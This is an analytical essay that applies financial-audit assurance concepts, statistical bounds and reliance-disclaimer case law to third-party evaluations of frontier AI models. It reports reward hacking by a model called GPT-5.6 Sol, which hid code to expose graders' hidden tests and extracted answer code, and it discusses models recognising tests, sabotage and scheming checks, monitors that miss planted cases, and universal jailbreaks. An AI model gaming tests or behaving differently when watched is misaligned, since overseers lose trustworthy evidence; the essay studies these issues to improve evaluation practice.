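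Optimistic estimates of inherent and control risk reduce the direct testing the formula requires. If a reviewer puts inherent risk at 10% and control risk at 50%, the combined risk is already 5%, so the reviewer could meet a 5% target with tests that are certain to miss the error. Financial auditors must still test every material item directly, whatever their estimates. AI evaluators have no such rule, and nobody has a long record of misaligned models from which to estimate inherent risk. A cautious reviewer would set both risks at 100%, which would require tests that miss only 5% of cases. Few people would claim that today's tests for misalignment are that reliable.

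The formula also goes wrong if the reviewer repeats the company's check. Suppose Calder uses a monitor to catch bad behaviour, and Firth Lab runs the same monitor over the same transcripts. Firth Lab will miss whatever Calder missed, so its detection risk is close to 100% and the audit risk in the first example is about 40%. Multiplying the risks makes sense only if detection risk is the chance of missing the errors that got past the company.

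### Whether readers notice the difference

In 1997 the IAASB's predecessor proposed that reviewers describe their work and let readers infer the level of assurance, on a scale from absolute to low. Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000), in *Understanding assurance services reports*, tested this on shareholders. The reports covered either past or prospective information and described either more or less work. Shareholders trusted the reports about past information more, but the amount of work described did not affect their trust.

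This is a problem for AI evaluators, who often describe their methods carefully but leave readers to decide how much confidence those methods justify. Readers may not work that out, even from a good description.

Readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance more easily when a report compares the two directly. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, compared reports with and without a statement contrasting the evidence and assurance at each level. Without the statement, readers couldn't tell the levels apart. When only the limited assurance reports contained it, only readers who knew more about assurance could tell them apart. When both kinds of report contained it, less informed readers could too.

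ISAE 3000 requires only limited assurance reports to compare the two levels of assurance. They must state that their assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been. This version helped only the better-informed readers. Extending the comparison to both kinds of report would take one more sentence.

Recent experiments have mostly used sustainability reports, where companies in many countries can choose the level of assurance. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing Expectations* that fewer than 10% of the large US companies that published such reports for 2023 chose reasonable assurance. They gave 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for small investors, a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use. Each participant also saw an assurance report at one of the two levels.

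The students were less confident in the disclosure when it had limited rather than reasonable assurance, but they were still more confident in it than the auditors were. With reasonable assurance, there was no gap between the two groups. Auditors' confidence is an imperfect standard, but they know better than most people how little work a limited assurance report can involve.

The experiment probably overstates how well readers understand assurance levels, because participants had to answer questions about the level correctly before they could continue. Newspaper readers and busy directors don't have to pass such a check.

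*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) gives an idea of how many people would misidentify the level of assurance in a report. The researchers explained the levels to 87 graduate business students in Egypt and then showed them assurance reports. Afterwards, 39 of the students (45%) misidentified the level, and the researchers excluded them.

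The remaining 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance on all six measures, including willingness to invest. This is fairly weak evidence, because everyone saw the limited assurance report first and could probably guess that the next one was meant to look stronger. The 45% may be the more important result, because these were business students who had just read an explanation, and most readers of a system card get none.

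The students also reacted about equally to audit firms and other reviewers, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. If the result holds, an AI evaluator would not need to be an accounting firm for readers to believe its stated level of assurance. That would make it more important for evaluators to use the terms honestly.

### Four levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, auditors mostly have black-box access, meaning they can query a model and read its output. Gray-box access also lets auditors see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them see all of them. Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates for these audits are very uncertain.

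| Level | Main access | Duration | What the auditor must assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, the chain of thought and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, samples of logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Months at least | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
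| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

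They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could, for example, be companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Unlike an AAL-1 audit, an AAL-2 audit checks much of what reviewers now take on trust from developers. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but would miss a gap between the company's documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model under review is the one in use. These checks could expose a developer that had published only its best results or had changed a model after the review.

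OpenAI's new embedded assessments have some features of AAL-2. Apollo Research's project is about the right length for AAL-2, but it covers only subversion. AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices, so four specialists with separate remits do not provide an AAL-2 audit unless someone reviews those practices too. The largest developers should be able to afford an audit, and a shortage of qualified people is probably the bigger obstacle.

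### How the two scales compare

AAL-1 takes its name from limited assurance, and its sample conclusion has a similar form: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The name still overstates the assurance provided, because ISAE 3000 also requires independence, quality control and suitable criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards.

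AAL-2 falls between the two audit levels. Its auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, as they would for reasonable assurance, but they assume that the company is not deceiving them, whereas ISAE 3000 also covers intentional errors. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. This is closer to an agreed-upon procedures report, because readers still have to judge whether the model is safe.

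AAL-3 most closely matches reasonable assurance. AAL-4 goes further than ordinary auditing and draws on how arms control treaties are verified, where each side expects the other to cheat.

An AAL can't match limited or reasonable assurance exactly, because those terms describe confidence in a particular statement, while an AAL also depends on how much of the company the auditor examines. A reviewer could get reasonable assurance in a week that Anthropic's board had received a risk report on time. Another could spend three years inside a company with white-box access and still not know whether its model would behave well in a situation that nobody had tested. A single AAL for the whole audit wouldn't show how confidence varies from one statement to another.

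ISAE 3000 lets reviewers give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own assurance level. An AI auditor could similarly report an AAL for its access and an assurance level beside each claim. The report would be longer, but a board could see which claims had been checked thoroughly.

### Assurance about misalignment

A reviewer needs criteria for judging a claim. Under ISAE 3000, these must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria allow different reviewers to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify.

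The claim that a model poses a very low risk from misalignment currently fails this test, because developers and evaluators have not agreed on a threshold for "very low", a list of behaviours that count as misaligned or a standard set of tests. Even a threshold that one company writes for itself can be disputed, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research showed.

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, because a reviewer who doesn't know what counts as an error can't say whether one came to their attention. Without suitable criteria for misalignment, a report from Firth Lab that nothing suggested Heron was misaligned would be an informal opinion, however carefully the lab had worked.

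Reviewers can still examine narrower claims. ISAE 3000 allows assurance on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect and the report is clear about its limits. The four claims that Apollo is testing at OpenAI would need different treatment:

- That training did not reward subversion is a claim about the past. With the training records and an agreed definition of subversion, a reviewer could probably reach reasonable assurance for particular training runs.
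- That models have not attempted subversion during internal use is also about the past, but the evidence depends on monitors that might have missed something. Limited assurance is realistic until somebody has measured how often they do.
- That strong tests do not bring out subversion depends on what "strong" means. For now, a reviewer can mainly report which tests it ran and what happened.
- That a model's reasoning would give subversion away is partly a prediction about cases nobody has seen. A reviewer can report how often monitors caught planted examples, but this gives much less confidence about a model that is trying to hide its intentions.

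These levels are judgements about what the evidence could support, and Apollo has not promised any of them. They also depend on access, since a reviewer who saw only records OpenAI had chosen could not give reasonable assurance even on the first claim.

Developers could write the missing criteria themselves, as companies already do for sustainability. CFA Institute (2024) notes that the criteria for assurance of Coca-Cola's 2022 report included company-specific manuals, and encourages investors to judge whether such criteria seem reasonable. ISAE 3000 permits them if the result doesn't mislead readers. On that basis, Anthropic's annual third-party check could give reasonable assurance. The report would need a prominent warning that it covered only procedure, but the experiments suggest that many readers would miss the warning.

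Regulators could raise the required level of assurance in stages, as Australia is doing for climate reports (AUASB, 2025). California planned to move from limited assurance of greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to reasonable assurance in 2030. That schedule is plausible because people broadly agree on how to measure carbon dioxide emissions. For misalignment, a deadline for reasonable assurance could push developers and evaluators to agree on whatever was easiest to test, and a reviewer could then give a confident opinion on the wrong question. It would be safer to begin with claims about training records, monitoring and containment, because a good reviewer could already say what would make those claims false.

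## What a test that finds nothing shows

Like limited assurance engagements, many AI tests end in a negative finding, meaning that the testers looked for a problem and did not find it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find the problem if it existed.

### Four statements that sound alike

Readers easily confuse four statements. Most of the examples here come from GPT-5.6, a family of models OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. The most capable is GPT-5.6 Sol.

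- Not tested. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, the company placed both below its High danger threshold for AI self-improvement. It had not run its self-improvement tests on either.
- Tested and not found. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol AI safety research to do and looked for sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it confirmed no cases. Either Sol did not sabotage those runs or the testers could not recognise it.
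- Below a threshold. Sol scored 43.5% on questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, where OpenAI's threshold was 54%. A model below a threshold can still have a good deal of the ability.
- Shown to be absent. This needs a check of every case. A reviewer could show that none of Calder's 400 test runs reached the internet by reading complete network logs for all 400. Nobody can check every conversation a model might have.

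OpenAI's reason for its claim about self-improvement was that the July version of Sol was below the threshold and the August version performed much like it on several general tests. This is a sensible inference, but it covers only Sol, and someone who read only the introduction would think that OpenAI had tested both models.

OpenAI handled a skipped biology test better. It uses three tests to judge whether a model has reached its highest danger level in biology, and a majority decides. Two had already come back below their thresholds, so the third could not change the result. The July version had come closest to the threshold on the skipped test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. On the other two it had scored 7.6% against 30%, and 13.7% against 90%. Because OpenAI explained the omission, readers can ask whether a majority vote is a good rule.

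### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, simple arithmetic gives the highest plausible failure rate. Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent.

1. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. By convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
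3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 100 clean runs (runs without a failure) give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 2.95%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI policies in simulated environments, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. The same bound at 95% confidence requires 59.

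The bound means that a model with a true rate above 3% would rarely have passed. It does not mean that the true rate is 3%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower.

A small test puts only a loose bound on a model's success rate. The UK institute ran Sol ten times against a simulated network called Doing Life, and Sol never completed the attack, but the upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. Sol also reached step 21 of 23 in three of the attempts, so the result is weak evidence that it can't complete the attack.

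Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the chance that 100 runs show no failures is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. It could estimate such a low rate because it replayed past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. When OpenAI checked the method on an earlier model, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method works for failures that come up in ordinary conversations, but it would do little to find one that appears only when, say, a model has a chance to copy itself.

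The same arithmetic applies to reading transcripts. Anthropic's July search found three breaches among 141,006 test runs. If each breach took up one run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 98% chance of missing all three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have had to read about 89,000.

### When a better test beats a bigger one

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. So a test of that size, though good evidence about common failures, provides almost none about rare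 ones.

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to fix this. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model gives no information when it fails. The numbers are illustrative, but they make a good case for trying a test on a model known to have the problem, because otherwise nobody knows how informative a clean result is.

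### The conditions behind the number

A bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled, including the model version, prompts, tools and time limits. The runs also have to be independent. Firth Lab gave Heron 40 tasks with five attempts at each. If Heron had failed all 200 attempts and they had been independent, the bound would have been 1.5%. But repeated attempts at one task tend to fail for the same reason, so the 200 attempts could be equivalent to as few as 40 independent runs, with a bound of about 7%.

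*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on bounding the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task, warns that the main risk of such bounds is that people will treat them as unconditional safety claims. The bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

More advanced methods have the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to bound the chance that the next input will cause a previously unseen failure. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as it falls below a limit chosen beforehand. Ordinary bounds become unreliable if testers keep checking and stop when they like the result. But the paper's bound still applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and attackers won't choose theirs that way.

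OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The best attack it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards, but the 0% applies only to that attack. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects further work to find similar ones.

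### Why AI tests understate

Most of the errors in capability tests push the result down, because a model can fail for many reasons other than lack of ability.

Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to get the model's best performance, is the most familiar cause. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65% on a set of questions about making biological weapons, partly because it refused to answer some of them. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 83.8%, above the 80% threshold. The true figure is probably in between. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but it also wrote in the introduction to the August system card that testing at maximum reasoning effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities". "Lower bound" is the right description, because more reasoning does not make up for poor prompts or tools.

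Short tests miss abilities that take time to use. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Sol had at most six hours for each problem. In another, it researched software weaknesses for several days and found credible leads in well-defended programs.

Testers may also have a different checkpoint from the one customers get. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol. For the August update, OpenAI took its hacking results from "near-final" checkpoints and said it did no further training meant to improve hacking skills. OpenAI was right to disclose this, but outsiders cannot check the claim, and training for one purpose can improve other skills.

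A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The UK institute found signs of such recognition in 3.2% of Sol's runs in one sabotage test and 9% in another. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed tests less often or just mentioned them less often. Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test barely changes the bound, since losing 160 of 1,000 clean runs raises it only from 0.3% to 0.36%. The bigger danger is recognition that leaves no trace in the text. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a thousand clean runs may provide no more evidence than one.

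Changes to a model after release can make a test result out of date. After the August update, ChatGPT had a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which still had the July version. An outside report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" from June therefore did not cover the model that most people used under that name in August.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated Sol's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

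The measurement failed because Sol cheated. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
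|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have solved the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

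METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

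The conclusion was probably right, because full automation is a very high bar and no existing model was so close that a modest improvement would reach it. OpenAI's published tests supported the conclusion. Sol fixed only some of a set of research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days, and it often relied on a narrow set of strategies when improving another model. But the scores came from the developer, and a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it. The same evidence would not have supported a more precise claim, such as that Sol sped up research by less than half.

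In an earlier evaluation, in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR extended its finding of low risk from GPT-5 to the new model partly because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, training incentives, or the tools and access it had. The measurement then confirmed that the model was on trend, whereas the evaluation of Sol had to rely on the trend instead of a measurement.

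Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly overt, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected them. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Without deep access to the developer's systems, tests before release cannot determine whether it has. METR has since proposed that developers share evidence about internal incidents and about whether their agents could get away with serious harm.

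### How to word a negative finding

People who summarise someone else's finding tend to leave out its conditions. In its system card, OpenAI accurately reported that METR did not consider the time horizon robust, but left out the three estimates and the long-term trend. It attributed METR's judgement to other test results and incident reports, although METR had discussed the incidents mainly in connection with the model's behaviour. A board member who read only the summary would not know that the trend had mattered.

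Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models, which is reassuring only if those models were safe. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The company had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and any mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5. A comparison should therefore name the earlier model and the assessment it relies on.

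Suppose Firth Lab also tests Heron for sabotage and finds none. "Heron does not sabotage research" would be far too strong. A better version would be:

"We ran the 11 January checkpoint of Heron on 300 different research tasks, each with an eight-hour limit, and read its full reasoning. We found no sabotage. Heron mentioned being tested in 27 runs. If the other 273 were independent and typical of Calder's use, the 95% upper bound on the rate of sabotage we could recognise is 1.1%. We had previously planted sabotage in 50 runs by another model and recognised it in 41. We have not tested later versions or longer tasks."

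If Calder plans to give Heron 50,000 research tasks a month, a rate of 1.1% would mean 550 cases of sabotage a month, so the test cannot support a claim that the number of cases will be small. The reviewers also missed about one in five of the planted cases, which raises the bound on all sabotage to about 1.3%, or more if deliberately hidden sabotage is harder to catch.

Firth Lab should also write a short summary of its result itself, because other people will quote one. "No sabotage found in 300 runs of the January checkpoint, none longer than eight hours" fits in a press release, and it shows a later reviewer that the released model still needs testing.

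## Telling others not to rely on a review

A short summary like Firth Lab's can reach people it was not meant for. A testing institute might use it to decide what to skip, and an insurer might use it to set a price. Auditors have dealt with unintended readers for decades, mostly by adding a reliance disclaimer to the report. A disclaimer of opinion is different, because it means the auditor lacked evidence. An auditor can finish the work, be confident of the result and still tell most readers not to rely on it.

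### How auditors limit who may rely on a report

| Method | What the auditor does | Where it leaves an outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed report | Addresses the report to particular people, such as a company's shareholders | Can often read it, but the auditor wrote it for somebody else |
| Restricted-use report | Names the permitted users and states that nobody else should use it | Has a clear notice not to use it |
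| "Bannerman" paragraph | Accepts responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body (UK) | Relies on the report at their own risk |
| Hold-harmless letter | Shows an outsider the report or audit files only after the outsider promises not to sue | Sees more, but gives up any claim |
| Reliance letter | Agrees that a named outsider may rely on the report, usually for one purpose and with a limit on damages | Can sue, within the limit |

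A bank considering a loan may want to see the auditor's files on the borrower. With a hold-harmless letter, the bank gives up its right to sue the auditor, reads the files and does its own checking. With a reliance letter, it can hold the auditor responsible for the work, so the auditor will probably charge more and look harder at whatever matters for the loan. A reliance letter is the only method in the table that gives an outsider more rights.

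### Hedley Byrne and Caparo

The modern law on careless statements began with a phone call between two banks. In August 1958 the advertising agency Hedley Byrne was booking space for Easipower, a manufacturer of electric blankets, and would have to pay the media companies itself if Easipower didn't. It asked its bank whether Easipower was good for £8,000 to £9,000. The bank phoned Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, which gave a reassuring answer free of charge and without accepting responsibility for it. Hedley Byrne's bank passed the answer on with its own disclaimer.

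Easipower was surviving on Heller's loans at the time, and it collapsed within months. Heller had security for its loans and got all its money back with interest. Hedley Byrne recovered about £2,200 of the £17,700 it was owed.

In 1963 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that someone who makes a careless statement can be liable for financial loss even to a person they have no contract with. Hedley Byrne, the agency that brought the case, still lost, because the bank Heller couldn't have taken on a responsibility that it had expressly refused. The agency had relied on a statement that passed through two banks, and neither accepted responsibility for it.

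The House of Lords limited auditors' duty of care in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then took the company over. It sued the auditors, Touche Ross, claiming that it had relied on Fidelity's audited accounts, which reported a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have reported a loss of over £400,000. The Lords had to decide only whether the auditors would have owed Caparo a duty if these claims were true.

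In Caparo v Dickman, the House of Lords decided that a company's auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more shares. It reasoned that a duty arises when someone gives a statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose, and the recipient relies on it for that purpose. The law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can oversee the company's managers, not to help anyone choose shares.

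Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech, feared what an American judge had called "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He also thought a wider duty would let strangers take the benefit of an expert's work for any purpose they liked. He endorsed an earlier opinion by Lord Denning about a man who invested £2,000 after seeing a company's accounts. Denning thought the accountants owed the man a duty for the £2,000, because they knew he needed the accounts for that decision. Denning did not think the duty covered another £200 the man invested after two months with the company.

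Denning's distinction would matter a lot for AI. An evaluator might owe a developer's board a duty over the release of one version of a model, but probably not over a version released two months later. The harder problem is that nobody has defined the purpose of most AI evaluations, as the law has for company audits. If an evaluator tests a model for a developer, publishes a blog post and briefs a testing institute, it isn't obvious whose decision the work was meant to inform.

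### Bannerman and Barclays

Caparo left open what happens when an auditor knows that a particular lender will read the accounts. In *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, a Scottish judge held in 2002 that the auditors could owe the bank a duty because they knew it would use the accounts in its lending decisions, even though they had not prepared the accounts for the bank. He noted that they could have disclaimed responsibility. The appeal court agreed in 2005. *Alice in Wonderland (or how to extract millions from auditors)* (Macdonald, 2007) reports that the court upheld the view that the bank had a potential claim without showing that the auditors intended it to rely on the accounts. Both courts ruled on whether the claim could succeed in law, and neither had found the auditors careless.

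The accountants' professional body reacted quickly, recommending a standard paragraph in January 2003, which ICAEW's *The Audit Report and Auditors' Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2018) updates. In it, the auditor writes that the report is solely for the company's members (its shareholders) as a body, that the work had no other purpose, and that "we do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those members.

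ICAEW warns auditors that later behaviour could override the paragraph, for example if they discuss the accounts with a lender as though the lender could rely on them. An auditor who learns that a particular outsider may rely on the report should normally write to that outsider to refuse responsibility. If lenders want assurance, the auditor can offer them a separate engagement.

*Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015) tested the paragraph in court. Barclays and Lloyds had agreed to lend up to £250 million to a hotel group, Von Essen, which had to provide audited accounts so that the banks could check its finances. Von Essen hired Grant Thornton to audit these accounts, in addition to the audits the law required. Two Von Essen employees deceived the auditors, the group collapsed, and Barclays sued over losses of about £45 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Clause & Effect*.

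Grant Thornton denied that it had been careless, but the judge didn't need to decide whether it had. The reports were two pages long, with the disclaimer on the first. According to CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report*, the judge accepted that Grant Thornton had expected Barclays to receive them, and that a duty could have existed without the disclaimer. But the disclaimer was clear, and Barclays had no contract with the auditors and hadn't paid them. Fieldfisher's *Triumph Of The Disclaimer* (2015) reports that the judge described the bank as, in one sense, "seeking a free ride".

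The judge also had to decide whether the disclaimer was reasonable, because Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 doesn't let people unreasonably exclude liability for negligence. He found that it was, because Barclays was a sophisticated business that knew such clauses were common. But the House of Lords had found it unreasonable to exclude liability to ordinary house buyers who had paid for careless surveys that their mortgage lenders arranged, and had struck down the terms that did so.

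Disclaimers therefore give reviewers strong but incomplete protection. isurv's *Bank of Scotland v Messrs Fuller Peiser* records that valuers owed a lender no duty because of a clear disclaimer, even though the lender had asked them directly for their report on a hotel and told them that its loan depended on it. In 2023, however, a junior High Court judge refused to dismiss a claim by Amathus Drinks and others against an auditor that had certified a company's net assets. Clyde & Co's *The Silver Bullet that missed* (2023) reports that he thought the claimants had an "entirely realistic prospect" of showing that the auditor had accepted responsibility for the figure, despite a similar disclaimer. Travers Smith's *Auditors' disclaimer dodged, for now* lists Barclays' greater financial sophistication among the differences between the Barclays case and this one. The decision only let the claim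 continue, and it doesn't bind other courts.

These cases wouldn't govern an American evaluator working for a Californian developer, and Lord Bridge remarked on how much the law varies between US states. They are still useful for AI because the judges had to explain why a reader should or shouldn't be able to rely on someone else's checking.

### Protecting the reviewer and warning the reader

A reliance disclaimer can protect the reviewer from legal claims and warn the next reviewer to check for itself. The Bannerman paragraph protects the reviewer well, but the features that make it effective in court are largely why it is a poor warning.

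ICAEW wants the same disclaimer in the same place in every report, because consistency makes the auditor's legal position clearer. But readers learn nothing about an audit from wording that appears on excellent and terrible ones alike. The disclaimer also applies equally to the whole report, while a useful warning would identify the doubtful input, such as a cash balance that the auditor had confirmed only through the company's own mail.

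ICAEW denies that the paragraph devalues an audit. The auditor must still follow the auditing standards, and the law mostly stops auditors from limiting the company's own claims against them. This is a good answer for company audits, because the company can still sue if it is harmed. It is less convincing for AI, because the developer is usually the evaluator's client and has little reason to sue over a report that was too favourable.

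A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a reviewer misses a flaw 20% of the time. The next reviewer repeats the work only 20% of the time, and also misses the flaw in 20% of those cases. The chance that both miss it is 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 16.8%. A disclaimer could change this in several ways:

- If it persuades the next reviewer to repeat the work half the time, and the original reviewer stays just as careful, the chance falls to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%.
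- If the legal protection also makes the original reviewer less careful, so that they miss 30% of flaws, the chance is 18%. The warning has worked, but the result is slightly worse than with no disclaimer.
- If the original reviewer is less careful and the next reviewer ignores the warning, the chance is about 25%.

With these invented numbers, a disclaimer has to change the reader's behaviour a good deal to make up for even a modest loss of care.

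There is some evidence that readers don't heed such wording. Barclays claimed it had relied on the audits, and that Grant Thornton must have known the bank would not take separate advice on the accounts. The judge thought anybody at the bank who read the reports would have understood the disclaimer. If both were right, a large bank had a clear warning on the first of two pages and still didn't check. Court cases are a biased sample, though, because readers who check for themselves rarely end up in court, and a claimant has to argue that it relied on the report. In the experiments on assurance levels, many readers also missed or misunderstood wording meant to limit their confidence.

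Lenders can also respond to a disclaimer without checking anything. Fieldfisher advised banks to have reports addressed to them, negotiate the disclaimers, and take security for their loans. Taking security makes sense for a bank, which can recover its money by selling a hotel. A testing institute that relies on a bad evaluation has nothing comparable to sell, so for AI the disclaimer has to lead to actual checking.

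### What METR and the testing institutes disclaim

METR's early disclaimer against relying on its work was about its role. In 2024, after some confusion over whether it was an auditor, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect a release.

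METR also explained that it didn't have enough access to evaluate GPT-4 properly. It couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version, in which OpenAI had made improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses METR had seen. This explanation is much more useful than a Bannerman paragraph, because a later reviewer would know to test the final version and try further training. But METR wrote it after people had misunderstood the work, and many of them probably never saw the correction.

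In its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. In a footnote, METR explained that both sides informally understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and that the review had led to no changes in its conclusions or tone.

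This is a real warning, and it does little to protect METR from claims. It gives a reason specific to the review and separates what OpenAI could have done from what it did. OpenAI also deserves some credit for approving a post in which METR disclosed OpenAI's power to block parts of it.

Even so, the footnote mostly describes METR's relationship with OpenAI for the public and gives a testing institute no guidance on what to check. A reader could accept that METR isn't a formal overseer and still rely completely on its finding that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. A better note would have included a recommendation that later reviewers reproduce some of the OpenAI benchmark scores behind that finding.

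Testing institutes have made a similar point about their role. When the British government set up its institute in November 2023, it wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, because existing techniques might not support that judgment. The statement was honest, and it was also wise because companies might otherwise blame the institute for a bad release.

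If evaluators and institutes both decline to vouch for a model, the developer alone is responsible for its safety. This is reasonable if everyone knows it. But if the developer, evaluators and institutes all relied on one another, the public would be in roughly the same position as Hedley Byrne after the two banks had passed on the reference, with an assurance for which no one had accepted responsibility.

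### How OpenAI describes the same work

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that outside assessments "help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots," increase transparency and guard against self-confirmation. It listed METR's report on GPT-5 among its examples of published work. METR had been saying since 2024 that its earlier work did not amount to meaningful oversight.

These descriptions don't quite contradict each other, because a test can support a claim without being formal oversight, and METR calls the Sol evaluation an excellent step forward. But "validate" suggests that somebody checked the claim and found it true, and a busy reader who sees METR's name next to that word is unlikely to look for a footnote in a different post.

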